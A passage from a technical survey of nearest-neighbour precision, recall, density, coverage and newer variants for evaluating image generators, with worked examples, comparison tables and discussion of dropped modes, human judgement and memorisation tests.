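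Researchers also use the metric for more than ranking image generators. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, use it to track the loss of variety when models train repeatedly on generated images. *Fast and Useful* (2026) computes precision and recall with newer embeddings to see which sets of generated images make good training data. Within families of generators, recall on DINOv3 features correlated with classifier accuracy at 0.87, while precision correlated at −0.57.

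*Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* (2026) uses the average of precision and recall to choose between snapshots with acceptable FIDs. In the twelve selected snapshots, precision ranged from 0.30 to 0.62 and recall only from 0.01 to 0.09, so differences in precision probably determined most of the choices.

Scores from different papers are rarely comparable, even for the same generator. The table shows precision followed by recall. The Inception scores come from Vashist and Li, and the DINOv2 scores come from *The Fault in Our Metrics*, which uses 100,000 images per set and scales every embedding to length 1.

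| Generator | Inception-v3, k = 3 | DINOv2, k = 3 | DINOv2, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 0.87, 0.28 | 0.29, 0.17 | 0.12, 0.06 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 0.81, 0.49 | 0.24, 0.43 | 0.08, 0.18 |
| DiT-XL/2 (diffusion) | 0.83, 0.57 | 0.52, 0.61 | 0.26, 0.35 |

The generators' FIDs are similar in the two papers, so most of the gaps probably come from the metric's settings. Those settings also change the conclusions. BigGAN has the highest precision of the three with Inception features, but DiT-XL/2 is far ahead with DINOv2. DiT-XL/2 has higher precision than recall with Inception features, which suggests that its main fault is missing variety, but its recall is higher with DINOv2, which suggests that the fault is image quality.

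Smaller choices also affect the scores. When DINOv2 features are not scaled to length 1, BigGAN and Priming-L, a one-step generator from 2026 with a much better FID, both have a precision of 0.46 at k = 3. Scaling the features lowers BigGAN's precision to 0.29 but barely changes Priming-L's, which is 0.45. Vashist and Li warn that the version of the Inception weights can also shift the scores. *RA-ClipScore* (2026) lists StyleGAN-XL with a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.76, while Vashist and Li's table lists 0.81 and 0.49.

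The number of images has a weaker effect, but a score from the 1,300 images of one ImageNet class still isn't comparable with one from 50,000 images of all classes. With fewer images, the balls are larger, so more stray samples fall inside them.

A fair comparison therefore uses the same code, embedding, k and sample counts for every model, and includes a second set of real images as a baseline. That baseline can score well below 1, and a generator can exceed it. *The Fault in Our Metrics* reports a precision of 0.76 for real ImageNet photographs, using Inception features and k = 3, while Vashist and Li list 0.83 for DiT-XL/2. DiT-XL/2 probably scores higher because it uses guidance, which favours typical images, and these lie where the balls around real images overlap most.

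## Repairs to the nearest-neighbour metrics

IPR has two known defects. A single outlier can produce a perfect precision score, and real photographs compared with other real photographs score only about 0.75. Researchers have proposed at least eight replacements since 2020. Most keep IPR's nearest-neighbour balls but count something different, and some reintroduce a problem that IPR had solved.

### Outliers and identical distributions

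Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, replaced precision with density and recall with coverage. Both use only the balls around the N real samples, each reaching to the k-th nearest real neighbour. With M generated samples,

density = (1/kM) × Σ (number of real balls that contain y),

where the sum runs over the generated samples y, and

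coverage = (number of real balls that contain at least one generated sample)/N.

Under density, falling inside a real outlier's huge ball adds only 1/k to a generated sample's score, whereas under IPR it earns full credit. Coverage draws balls only around real samples, so a stray generated sample can't inflate it. This also means we need to compute the balls only once per data set, rather than once per model.

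In the earlier example on a line, the real samples were at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, the generated ones at 0.5, 1.2, 1.4, 6 and 7.5, and k was 1. The first three generated samples lie in two balls each, and the last two lie only in the outlier's ball, so density is 8/5 = 1.6. Moving the outlier from 10 to 4 lowers density by a quarter, to 1.2, while IPR precision falls from 1 to 0.6. Density therefore depends less on the outlier than IPR precision does, but it is not a proportion, and it exceeds 1 here even though two of the five generated samples are far from the data.

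When P = Q, both scores have known expected values. As shown earlier, a new real image lies in k of the N balls on average, so the expected density is exactly 1. For coverage, take one real sample and rank all the others, real and generated, by their distance from it. Its ball contains no generated sample exactly when the k nearest are all real. The nearest is real with probability (N − 1)/(M + N − 1), the next with probability (N − 2)/(M + N − 2), and so on, which gives

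E[coverage] = 1 − [(N − 1)(N − 2)…(N − k)] / [(M + N − 1)(M + N − 2)…(M + N − k)].

When the real and generated samples come from the same distribution, expected coverage is close to 1 − 1/2^k for large sets of equal size. It does not depend on the dimension or the kind of data, so Naeem and colleagues could choose k by calculation. With 10,000 samples per set, k = 5 gives 0.969. IPR has no such formula, because its expected value depends on how the balls overlap.

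In a test with two identical Gaussians in 64 dimensions, IPR gave a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.67, while density was 1.06 and coverage 0.97. Naeem and colleagues then shifted one Gaussian and added a single outlier. IPR precision rose as the generated samples moved towards a real outlier, and IPR recall rose in the reverse case, where the outlier was a generated sample. Density and coverage hardly changed. With StyleGAN images, adding the most isolated generated images to the rest raised recall by more than 11% on CelebA faces and 15% on bedrooms, but coverage by less than 2%.

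Density's resistance to outliers has limits. When Salvy and colleagues repeated the shifted-Gaussian test in 32 dimensions with 25,000 samples, a single real outlier made density lopsided. They also traced a density of 2.47 for a model trained on CIFAR-10 to outliers among the real photographs.

### Two images that cover everything

Recall can be perfect for a generator that produces only two images, which is a worse weakness than gradual inflation by outliers. Thanh-Tung and Tran (2020), in *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models*, describe a generator that has memorised only the two training images that are farthest apart, at distance D. If the generated set consists of these two images and k = 1, each ball has radius D. No training image is farther than D from either of them, so both balls contain the entire training set, and almost certainly the test images too. Recall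 is therefore 1, and precision is also 1 because both images are real.

The problem remains in a standard evaluation, which draws thousands of images, even though repeated copies shrink most of the balls to radius zero. Suppose 9,999 of 10,000 generated images are copies of the first image and the other is the second image. The second image has no neighbour closer than D, whatever the value of k, so its ball alone gives a recall of 1.

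This trick does not work on coverage. When k = 5, an image lies in about five of the 10,000 balls around real images on average, so two images cover around 0.1% of the data. The 2018 clustering estimate is more vulnerable than coverage but less vulnerable than recall. Thanh-Tung and Tran show that a generator can obtain a perfect curve by memorising one image per cluster and repeating each in proportion to its cluster's share of the real data. With the usual settings, that takes 20 images.

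### Inside and outside in high dimensions

*Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity* identifies a failure that occurs even without outliers. The real samples are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, and the generated samples over a concentric sphere of radius s. The two spheres share no points unless s = 1, so precision and recall should both be near 0 except when s is very close to 1. They are in low dimensions, but in high dimensions precision is near 1 for every smaller generated sphere and near 0 for every larger one, and recall does the reverse.

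This happens because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. Even neighbouring real samples are therefore about √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, and this distance is the radius of every real ball. By Pythagoras, a generated sample at radius s is about √(1 + s²) from the real ones. That distance is 1.12 at s = 0.5, which puts the sample inside the balls, and 1.49 at s = 1.1, which puts it outside them even though it is five times closer to the real sphere. The paper proves the result as the dimension goes to infinity, provided the number of samples grows more slowly than exponentially with the dimension. With unlimited samples, the balls would shrink onto the sphere and the effect would disappear.

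Photographs show the same pattern. The paper takes training images from CelebA and CIFAR-10, changes their contrast, and compares them with test images using VGG-16 features. Images washed out to 40% contrast had higher precision than images at full contrast or above, and badly over-exposed images had higher recall than washed-out ones. A generator whose images drift towards an average can therefore gain precision without gaining realism. Truncation also pulls outputs towards an average, so part of the precision it gains may come from this effect.

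The proposed repair uses the fact that the asymmetry reverses when the balls surround the other set. Complement precision is the share of generated samples whose own balls contain a real sample. Complement recall is the same as coverage. The symmetric versions take the smaller of each pair:

symPrecision = min(precision, complement precision) and symRecall = min(recall, coverage).

Both scores stayed below 0.5 for the washed-out and the over-exposed images.

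But complement precision depends on how far apart the generated samples are, so symPrecision brings back the problem with tightly packed samples. IPR precision was 1 in the earlier example of a collapsed model with five samples between 1.40 and 1.44. The balls around those samples contain no real sample, so complement precision and symPrecision are both 0. SymPrecision was also one of the two metrics that fell in Salvy and colleagues' earlier test with CIFAR-10 classes.

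### Soft edges and stricter coverage

IPR treats a sample just inside a ball as fully realistic and one just outside as not realistic at all. In 2023 Park and Kim replaced this hard edge with a probability. Their probabilistic precision gives all real balls one radius R, set at 1.2 times the average distance to the fourth-nearest neighbour. A real sample x supports a generated sample y with probability 1 − ‖x − y‖/R, or 0 beyond R. The score of y is the probability that at least one real sample supports it,

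1 − Π (1 − support from x),

and probabilistic precision is the average score. Recall swaps the two sets.

On the line, with k = 1, the average radius is 2.2 and R is 2.64. The three generated samples near the data score about 0.98 to 0.99, the one at 6 scores 0 and the one at 7.5 scores 0.05. Probabilistic precision is 0.60, so the outlier no longer makes the two distant samples count as realistic. However, because all real samples use the same radius, a large proportion of outliers enlarges it for all of them. That probably explains why Salvy and colleagues found the scores unstable when they replaced equal shares of the real and generated images with noise.

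Coverage has a different weakness, because a single generated sample is enough to cover a ball. Cheema and Urner (2023), in *Precision Recall Cover*, raise the minimum to k samples. Recall Cover draws a ball around each real sample, reaching to its k′-th nearest real neighbour, and counts the ball only if it contains at least k generated samples. Precision Cover does the same with the real and generated samples swapped. With their recommended setting of k′ = 3k, a region counts as covered once it has roughly a third of the generated samples that a perfect model would put there.

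Cheema and Urner prove that, for P = Q, both scores reach 1 with high probability if the samples are large enough. They also prove that Precision Cover finds every region where the data are dense enough relative to the model's output. For data in d dimensions, the second theorem requires k to exceed 9(d + 1) ln(2M) plus a small term. With Inception features and 10,000 samples, k would have to be more than 180,000, which is impossible because k cannot exceed the number of samples. The guarantee is therefore useful for data with few dimensions, but not for standard image features.

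The experiments in the two papers conflict, and each favours the metric its own paper introduced. Naeem and colleagues used comparison sets of MNIST images that covered fewer digits as the share of 0s grew. Coverage fell gradually, while recall hardly moved until 0s made up over 90% of the images. When Cheema and Urner removed whole digits one by one, recall and Recall Cover fell by about the right amount, but coverage stayed nearly flat until more than two thirds of the digits were gone.

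TopP&R, which Kim and co-authors proposed in 2023, estimates each support from a smoothed density and a topological criterion instead of balls around individual samples. One TopP&R evaluation of 1,000 real and 1,000 generated points in two dimensions did not finish within 30 minutes on a laptop, while IPR, density and coverage together took less than 0.1 seconds. TopP&R was also unstable in Salvy and colleagues' test with equal shares of noise.

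The other is α-precision, from Alaa and co-authors in 2022. It trains a network to embed the real data in a sphere and finds the smallest sphere that contains a fraction α of them. Let P_α be the share of generated samples inside that sphere. The summary score is

1 − 2∫|P_α − α| dα,

which is 1 if the generated samples are spread like the real ones. A model that produces only the most typical images has P_α = 1 for every α, and the score is then 0. So this measure of fidelity also penalises a lack of variety. Its partner, β-recall, works from spheres around the generated samples.

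### The 2025 sanity checks

Most of these papers tested a new metric against the failure that inspired it. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, collected the known failures, added some of their own and tested six pairs of metrics on all of them. They used 14 kinds of artificial comparison with 30 pass-or-fail criteria. Some criteria require only that a score move in the right direction, while others require it to come within 0.05 of 0 or 1 in extreme cases. The table shows four of the 30 criteria and the total number passed. In the fading-modes check, the model gradually shifts its output from nine of ten modes to the tenth.

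| Metric | Shift with one outlier | Fading modes | Nested spheres | Shift reaches 0 and 1 | Passed, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPR precision | fail | pass | fail | fail | 11 |
| Density | pass | fail | fail | pass | 18 |
| α-precision | pass | fail | pass | fail | 11 |
| Precision Cover | pass | fail | fail | pass | 10 |
| symPrecision | fail | fail | pass | fail | 10 |
| Probabilistic precision | pass | pass | fail | fail | 13 |
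| IPR recall | fail | fail | fail | fail | 9 |
| Coverage | pass | pass | fail | pass | 13 |
| β-recall | pass | fail | fail | fail | 9 |
| Recall Cover | pass | pass | fail | pass | 13 |
| symRecall | pass | fail | pass | fail | 9 |
| Probabilistic recall | pass | pass | fail | fail | 10 |

The totals depend on which checks the list includes, so a difference of one or two means little. Some failures also reflect disagreement about what a metric should measure. When a model produces some modes less often but doesn't drop them entirely, exact extreme recall stays at 1, yet Räisä and colleagues expect a diversity metric to fall.

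Density passed the most criteria, but in some high-dimensional checks with nested spheres it climbed to about 200. This happens because a generated sample near the centre of a cloud of real samples can lie inside the nearest-neighbour ball of every one of them. With 1,000 real samples and k = 5, such a sample has a density of 1,000/5 = 200.

No metric changed as it should when the two sets differed in one dimension and matched in many others, because the matching dimensions dominate the distance. All also failed to distinguish whole numbers from continuous values, though mostly where the rounding was very fine.

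The check on sample size used two unit cubes that share a fifth of their volume, so precision and recall should both be 0.2. In 64 dimensions, these cubes are offset by only about 0.025 along each axis, or 0.2 in total distance, while two random points in one cube are about 3.3 apart. Any distance-based metric will therefore score the two sets as almost identical. As both sets grew, no metric reached a stable value after 1,000 samples.

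Räisä and colleagues conclude that no existing metric can show whether a model is good in absolute terms. For comparisons between models, they advise checking how the scores change with data set size and whether several suitable metrics agree. They advise against IPR and symPrecision where outliers matter. They prefer IPR precision and both probabilistic scores for dropped, invented or collapsed modes, and symPrecision, symRecall and α-precision for distributions on nearby surfaces.

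Räisä and colleagues defend testing metrics on cubes and spheres, though real data don't look like them. They argue that simple cases isolate one fault at a time, and that a metric which fails them is unlikely to do better on more complex data. This is convincing for the nested spheres, since photographs with altered contrast show the same failure, but less so for whole numbers, which matter in tabular data and hardly matter in image embeddings.

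### Clipped Density and Clipped Coverage

Salvy and colleagues set out to produce scores with an absolute meaning, so that a score of 0.7 would mean the generated set does as well as one with 70% real samples and 30% worthless ones.

Clipped Density changes density in three ways. It caps every radius at the median radius. It limits each generated sample's contribution to 1, so samples in many balls can't compensate for samples in none. Finally, it divides the result by the real data's own score, computed for each real sample using the balls around the others, and caps the quotient at 1.

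In the example on the line, the median radius is 1, so capping the radii at the median shrinks the outlier's ball from 3–17 to 9–11. The three generated samples near the data score 1 each and the other two score 0, for an average of 0.6. Four of the five real samples lie in another real sample's ball, so the real data score 0.8. Clipped Density is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, compared with a density of 1.6. Capping the radii also makes the balls overlap less in sparse regions, so a realistic but unusual image may get less than full credit.

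Clipped Coverage counts the generated samples in each real ball, up to a maximum of k:

raw score = (1/N) × Σ min(generated samples in the ball around x, k)/k,

where the sum runs over the real samples x. The raw score is below 1 even for a perfect model, because some balls contain fewer than k generated samples by chance. Salvy and colleagues derive its expected value for every possible share of worthless samples and use that curve to convert raw scores into shares. For large sets of equal size and k = 5, the formulas give:

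| Share of worthless samples | Coverage | Clipped Coverage, raw | Clipped Coverage, converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.97 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.1 |

Ordinary coverage is still 0.87 when half the output is noise, since the other half reaches most of the balls.

Clipped Coverage approximates the point where the 2018 frontier crosses the diagonal, and no longer estimates extreme recall. The ball around a data point x holds a share k/N of the data, so with equal sets it contains about k × Q(x)/P(x) generated samples. Capping that count at k, dividing by k and averaging over the data gives Σ min(P, Q), the value at that crossing, which equals 1 minus the total variation distance. The metric therefore depends on relative densities again, which IPR had dropped. For the model with 80% ones and 20% sevens, the frontier crosses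 the diagonal at 0.70, but Clipped Coverage with k = 5 would be about 0.76, because its conversion assumes that the shortage is the same everywhere.

A model that omits half the data and a model that generates half its samples outside the data distribution both score 0.5 on Clipped Coverage. Clipped Density distinguishes them, because it is 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

In Salvy and colleagues' own tests on Gaussians and CIFAR-10, only the two clipped metrics behaved as intended throughout. The best scores for real generators were about 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and FFHQ, 0.7 on LSUN Bedroom and 1.0 on ImageNet. Salvy and colleagues interpret 0.4 as equivalent to 40% good samples and 60% bad ones. The bad samples in their calibration lie outside every ball, like pure noise, so a score of 0.4 does not mean that people would reject 60% of the images.

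### Matching samples one to one

*CADMA* deals with lenient coverage by letting each generated sample cover at most one real sample. It draws the usual balls around real samples but caps their radii at the average. A generated sample can be paired with a real one if it lies in the real sample's ball. A standard algorithm then finds the largest set of pairs in which no sample appears twice. With N real and N generated samples, the main score is the number of pairs in that set divided by N.

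Suppose the real samples are at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, and the generated samples are at 0.9, 10.6, 10.8, 11, 11.2 and 11.4. With k = 2, the generated sample at 0.9 lies in all three balls on the left, and each of the others lies in all three on the right. Every real ball contains a generated sample, so coverage is 1. But the sample at 0.9 can be paired with only one of the three real samples on the left, while all three on the right can be paired with different generated samples. With four pairs, the score is 4/6 = 0.67.

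Two further scores measure the imbalance. The "mode dropping" score is coverage minus the main score, here 1 − 0.67 = 0.33, because two of the six real samples, both on the left, have a generated sample nearby but no partner. The "mode collapse" score is the share of generated samples that lie in some real ball but have no partner, here also 2/6.

The first name, "mode dropping", is misleading. If the model's sample moves from 0.9 to 11.1, the model has dropped the left mode completely. Coverage and the main score are then both 0.5, so the "mode dropping" score falls to 0. *CADMA* states in a footnote that this score excludes real samples with no generated sample nearby. The score measures under-representation, which is closer to re-weighting. It can also be high when no mode is missing. If half a model's output is noise and the other half matches the data, the real regions have half as many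 generated samples as they should, and the score is about 0.5.

*CADMA* compares nine metrics in four controlled tests where a reference value falls linearly. In two tests, samples shift from several modes to one. In the other two, samples from outside the data replace valid ones. The table shows the average distance from the reference for five of the metrics.

| Metric | Gaussians, shifted | Gaussians, outliers | CIFAR-10, shifted | CIFAR-10, outliers | Average |
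|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPR recall | 0.206 | 0.214 | 0.252 | 0.179 | 0.213 |
| Coverage | 0.204 | 0.203 | 0.239 | 0.189 | 0.209 |
| Recall Cover | 0.088 | 0.085 | 0.108 | 0.090 | 0.093 |
| Clipped Coverage | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.035 |
| CADMA | 0.019 | 0.023 | 0.039 | 0.025 | 0.027 |

The team that designed the metric also chose the tests and the reference. In the two shift tests, the reference equals 1 minus the total variation distance, which both CADMA and Clipped Coverage estimate. Extreme recall stays at 1 until a mode vanishes, so even its exact value would differ from the reference by around 0.4 on average, more than IPR did. The large gap between the old and new metrics therefore arises partly because the new metrics estimate a different quantity, and partly because their estimates are better.

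The small gap between CADMA and Clipped Coverage is even weaker evidence. Clipped Coverage was closer in one of the four tests, and CADMA used k = 70, which its designers supported with a comparison on CIFAR-10, the data set used in two of the tests.

Results on real generators show why the main score should be read alongside the other two. For the diffusion model DiT-XL/2 on ImageNet, raising the guidance scale from 1.5 to 4 increased the main score from 0.786 to 0.826, although strong guidance reduces variety. IPR precision rose from 0.731 to 0.926, which suggests that more images fell inside real balls and could be matched. The loss of variety appeared only in the "mode collapse" score, which rose from 0.042 to 0.145. Matching adds about 1% to the running time, so computing all three scores takes little extra time.

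| Metric | What it counts | Failure repaired | Failure remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | Real balls around each generated sample | One outlier's ball is enough for full precision | Exceeds 1, so good samples can hide bad ones |
| Coverage | Real balls with at least one generated sample | Isolated generated samples inflate recall | A few samples can cover most of the data |
| symPrecision, symRecall | The smaller of two scores, with balls around either set | High-dimensional asymmetry | symPrecision falls when samples are packed |
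| Probabilistic precision and recall | Support that fades with distance | Hard edges and oversized balls | Unstable with many outliers |
| Precision Recall Cover | Balls with at least k samples of the other set | Coverage by a single sample | Precision Cover falls when samples are packed |
| TopP&R | Samples inside a smoothed support | Support estimates that follow outliers | Slow, and still unstable with many outliers |
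| Clipped Density | Real balls, with limits on radius and credit | Density above 1 | Less credit for realistic but unusual images |
| Clipped Coverage | Generated samples in each real ball, up to k | Coverage too high when much of the output is bad | Same score for missing data and foreign output |
| CADMA | One-to-one pairs of real and generated samples | One generated sample covering many real ones | "Mode dropping" score is 0 for a mode that is entirely absent |

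## Reading a result: dropped modes and sample quality

Precision and recall scores alone do not establish any of the four claims they are usually used to support: that a model drops modes, that its samples are good, that it generalises beyond its training data, or that it beats another model.

### "The model drops modes"

One of ImageNet's 1,000 classes holds about 0.1% of the data. If a model never generates that class, exact extreme recall falls from 1 to 0.999, and about ten images in a sample of 10,000 real ones have no counterpart. So small a fall would be visible if every other image counted as covered. But IPR recall is only about 0.7 even when real photographs take the place of generated ones, and at that level its standard error is about

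√(0.7 × 0.3/10,000) = 0.0046.

The missing class changes recall by less than a quarter of this.

The standard error of the difference between two independent evaluations is √2 times that of a single evaluation, or 0.0065. A drop in recall is therefore detectable at two standard errors only if it exceeds 0.013. If recall fell by exactly the missing share of the data, the smallest detectable mode would hold 1.3% of the data. In practice, recall falls by less. In the earlier ImageNet test, removing half the classes lowered it by only 0.15, or 31% of the missing share. At that rate, a dropped mode would have to hold about 4% of the data to be detected.

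| Images per set | Standard error of the difference | Smallest detectable mode if recall falls by its full share | If recall falls by 31% of its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.020 | 4.1% | 13% |
| 10,000 | 0.0065 | 1.3% | 4.2% |
| 50,000 | 0.0029 | 0.6% | 1.9% |

Evaluating both models on the same real images removes part of this noise, so somewhat smaller modes become detectable. The clustering estimate doesn't help detect the missing class. With 20 clusters, the class makes up about 2% of an average cluster, or ten of its 500 real images, and chance alone typically changes the cluster's total by 22.

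A dropped mode is much easier to detect when you know which one to look for. If a model produced a class at the correct rate of 0.1%, the probability of finding none in 10,000 of its images would be 0.999^10,000, or about 0.00005. A count of zero is strong evidence that the model underproduces the class, even after a search through all 1,000 classes. It doesn't prove that the model never produces the class, because finding none in n images only shows with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/n, which is 0.03% here. And if the classifier that labels the images mistakenly assigns 0.1% of all other images to the missing class, it will report about ten examples and hide the omission.

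Recall is the number of covered images divided by N, so it can't show which mode is missing. Losing 100 covered images from one class lowers it as much as losing one from each of 100 classes. The extra scores in *CADMA* distinguish under-represented regions from over-represented ones, but they don't show where either kind is.

If the data have labels, one can compute recall for each class. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, warn that 100 generated images per class are too few for robust estimates. If each class also has 100 real images, the standard error of its recall is about 0.046, so two models must differ by about 0.13 for the difference to be statistically significant. Even if the models had the same recall in every class, about 50 of 1,000 classes would show a difference that large by chance.

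Without labels, one can list the real images that the model represents worst. *The Fault in Our Metrics* sorts the real images by their distance to the nearest generated image. The average of these distances is the coverage half of Chamfer distance, the metric the paper proposes. The paper also averages each real image's distance over four generators, which picks out images that all four represent poorly.

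A real image near the top of such a list may simply be unusual. A second list, made with other real photographs instead of generated ones, helps to distinguish unusual images from missing modes. Images that rank high on both lists are hard to match with any sample of this size. A group of similar images that ranks high only on the model's list suggests a missing mode. The user can then generate more images and check whether any resemble that group.

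A model can also keep every class but lose variety within each. Fox, Swarup and Adiga (2025), in *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models*, measure this separately from dropped classes. Their recall cross-entropy depends on the distances from real samples to generated ones, and their recall entropy on the distances among generated samples. When they removed classes from images generated by ADM, 100 at a time, recall cross-entropy, coverage and Recall Cover all changed strongly. When they raised the guidance weight of DiT-XL/2, which makes images of the same class more alike, those three scores changed only slightly, and only recall entropy changed clearly. Steady coverage therefore doesn't rule out a loss of variety within classes.

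Stein and colleagues found a similar problem with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct images in a set. DiT-XL/2 had a higher overall score with strong guidance than with weak guidance for almost all embeddings, but a consistently lower score when it was computed within each class. They explain that the overall score mostly measures differences between classes.

### "Its samples are good"

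Precision is the share of generated images that lie close enough to real ones in a particular embedding, so it can be high even when the images look wrong to a person. *The Fault in Our Metrics* takes 5,000 photographs from the web, encodes them with an image compressor, adds noise to the codes and decodes them again. It then compares the damaged images with the originals, using DINOv2 features and k = 3. Precision and recall are 1.00 at every noise level tested, although the damage is visible. The test is lenient because each damaged image has its own original in the reference set, but it shows that the balls are wide enough to include visibly damaged images.

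In the largest comparison with human judgement, Stein and colleagues (2023) showed more than 1,000 paid participants one image at a time and asked whether it was real or generated. The 207,000 answers covered 41 models trained on four data sets. Each model's score was its human error rate, the share of answers that were wrong. Diffusion models had the highest error rates on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and LSUN-Bedroom and matched GANs on the FFHQ faces, although GANs often had the better FID.

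Stein and colleagues found that, outside CIFAR-10, no common metric computed on Inception features correlated strongly with human error. They attribute this mainly to the embedding. Heatmaps showed that, in face photographs, Inception usually relies on features outside the face. With DINOv2 features, the Fréchet distance agreed much better with human judgments. They also ruled out two other explanations: that the realistic models lacked variety, and that participants mistook rare photographs for fakes.

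Precision did not improve as reliably. High precision did not consistently go with high human error, even in embeddings where the Fréchet distance worked well. Stein and colleagues conclude that precision probably measures more than fidelity and recommend the Fréchet distance instead.

Fox and colleagues later used the same ratings to test other fidelity scores on DINOv2 features. Precision Cover, the Fréchet distance and their own precision cross-entropy all had correlations of at least 0.7 with human error on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Density correlated positively with human error on ImageNet but strongly negatively on CIFAR-10. These figures are rough because they come from 13 models on CIFAR-10 and nine on ImageNet. With nine models, a measured correlation of 0.7 is compatible with true values from about 0.1 to 0.9.

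*Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026) again finds that agreement between metrics and people depends strongly on the choice of embedding. But DINOv2 features don't fix precision's other weaknesses. In *Generate in Reconstruction Space, Match in Semantic Space* (2026), a generator that had collapsed almost completely still had high precision and density with DINOv2.

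Scores computed with an embedding are also less reliable for a model trained with that embedding. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* trains generators to lower the Fréchet distance directly. One generator trained with Inception features reaches an FID of 0.72, but versions trained with newer embeddings often look better despite having a worse FID. *The Fault in Our Metrics* evaluates two versions of the one-step generator pMF-H trained this way, using DINOv2 features with k = 1. The version trained only with Inception has a slightly better FID than the version trained with a different choice of embeddings (0.39 versus 0.43) but lower precision (0.26 versus 0.35).

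For this reason, *Generate in Reconstruction Space, Match in Semantic Space* adds two embeddings that were not used in training, DINOv2 and CLIP. The paper treats CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, as the stricter check because DINOv2 belongs to the same family as a network used in training.

A conclusion is more convincing if it holds in several embeddings. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) compares the variety of real and generated images using DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and Inception, and finds that the real images were at least as varied as the generated ones in all four. But the earlier comparison of BigGAN with DiT-XL/2 reversed when DINOv2 replaced Inception, so a claim about which of these models has higher precision has to specify the embedding.

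The direct way to test a claim that people will find the images realistic is to ask people whether each image is real or fake. With a thousand independent judgements, the measured error rate has a standard error of at most 0.016.

### "The model generalises"

A model that returns stored training images at random produces nothing new, but its scores are nearly perfect. Its outputs are real photographs, so comparing them with held-out photographs gives about the same result as the real-against-real baseline. If the reference set is the training set, precision is exactly 1, because every generated image lies at the centre of a ball.

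FID has the same weakness. *The Fault in Our Metrics* treats 50,000 ImageNet training images as if a model had generated them, and obtains an FID of 0.85 against the full training set. DiT-XL/2 has an FID of 1.92, so a generator that had memorised about 4% of ImageNet and produced only those images would get a better score.

This error comes from the estimators, not from the definition of the frontier. The exact frontier of a copying model is at the origin, as it is for the noiseless dog picture judged against white noise. The estimators don't detect this because a copied photograph and a new one of the same kind fall into the same clusters and balls.

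*How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (Alaa, van Breugel et al., 2021) therefore adds a third score, authenticity, which estimates the share of generated samples that are not copies of training samples. For each generated sample y, the test finds the nearest training sample x and flags y as a copy if no other training sample is closer to x than y is. Authenticity is the share of generated samples that are not flagged.

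They applied it to the 16 entries in a 2020 competition to generate artificial intensive-care records. The winning entry had added Gaussian noise to real records. Its precision and recall were competitive, but it was among the least authentic entries. A hospital that relied on the competition's ranking could have exposed its patients' data.

An authenticity score is hard to interpret without a baseline, because the test also flags many new samples. Suppose the training samples are scattered at random along a line and a perfect model generates a new sample y between two of them. The test compares the distance from y to its nearer neighbour with the gap on that neighbour's far side. It flags y unless the far gap is smaller than both gaps beside y. All three gaps have the same distribution, so the far gap is the smallest with probability 1/3. A perfect model that copies nothing would therefore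 have an authenticity of 0.33.

Alaa and colleagues interpret an authenticity of 0.4 as a sign that 60% of patients may have personal information exposed. That interpretation assumes the test almost never flags a new sample. It is safer to first compute the authenticity of held-out real samples, then look for models that score clearly lower.

In a related check on CIFAR-10, Stein and colleagues replaced the training images with test images, which the models could not have memorised, and recomputed authenticity and a second memorisation score, C_T. Neither score changed much, so something other than memorisation must have dominated them. Stein and colleagues suspect it was image fidelity for authenticity and a loss of variety for C_T.

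One can also compare distances to training and held-out images directly. Take equal numbers of both and find the nearest image to each generated one. If the model generalises, the nearest image should come from the training set about half the time. If a share c of the output consists of copies, the expected proportion rises to

½(1 − c) + c = ½ + c/2.

With 10,000 generated images, the standard error of the proportion is about 0.005. If 1% of the images are copies, the proportion rises by only 0.005, so the test can't reliably detect them. If 4% are copies, it rises by 0.02, about four standard errors, which is enough to detect. Near-duplicates shared by the training and held-out sets, which are common in CIFAR-10, weaken the test further.

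To find a small number of copies, someone has to look at the closest pairs of generated and training images. Stein and colleagues recommend ranking them by a calibrated pixel distance, which divides the distance to the nearest training image by the typical distance to other close ones. Without this correction, plain images such as a clear sky would look like copies of one another. They found exact copies from most of the models trained on CIFAR-10. They found no conclusive evidence of pixel-level copying on the three larger data sets, though a small share of DiT-XL/2's images, under 0.5%, closely reconstructed a training image. The method takes manual work and tuning, and it doesn't detect when a model combines pieces of several training images.

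### "Model A beats model B"

If model A's frontier lies above model B's everywhere, by more than the sampling error, A is better in that embedding for any balance of precision and recall. If the curves cross, the better model depends on the use. Suppose A has a rectangular frontier with precision 0.9 and recall 0.4, and B has one with precision 0.6 and recall 0.8. B has the larger area, 0.48 against 0.36, and the higher value on the diagonal, 0.6 against 0.4. A is still the better choice for someone who needs a few convincing pictures, but someone who needs varied training data may prefer B.

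Most comparisons also depend on how the user samples from each model. *Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) varies the guidance weight of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 1 to 8. Above 2, precision rises while recall and FID get worse, so a single pair of precision and recall scores describes a model at only one setting.

*Guidance in the Frequency Domain Enables High-Fidelity Sampling at Low CFG Scales* (2025) reports the following scores for DiT-XL/2 at a guidance weight of 5. Frequency-domain guidance treats coarse structure and fine detail separately. CADS is an earlier technique for making samples more varied.

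| Sampling method | Precision | Recall | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guidance | 0.92 | 0.30 | 21.48 |
| Ordinary guidance with CADS | 0.88 | 0.48 | 14.53 |
| Frequency-domain guidance | 0.90 | 0.48 | 13.90 |
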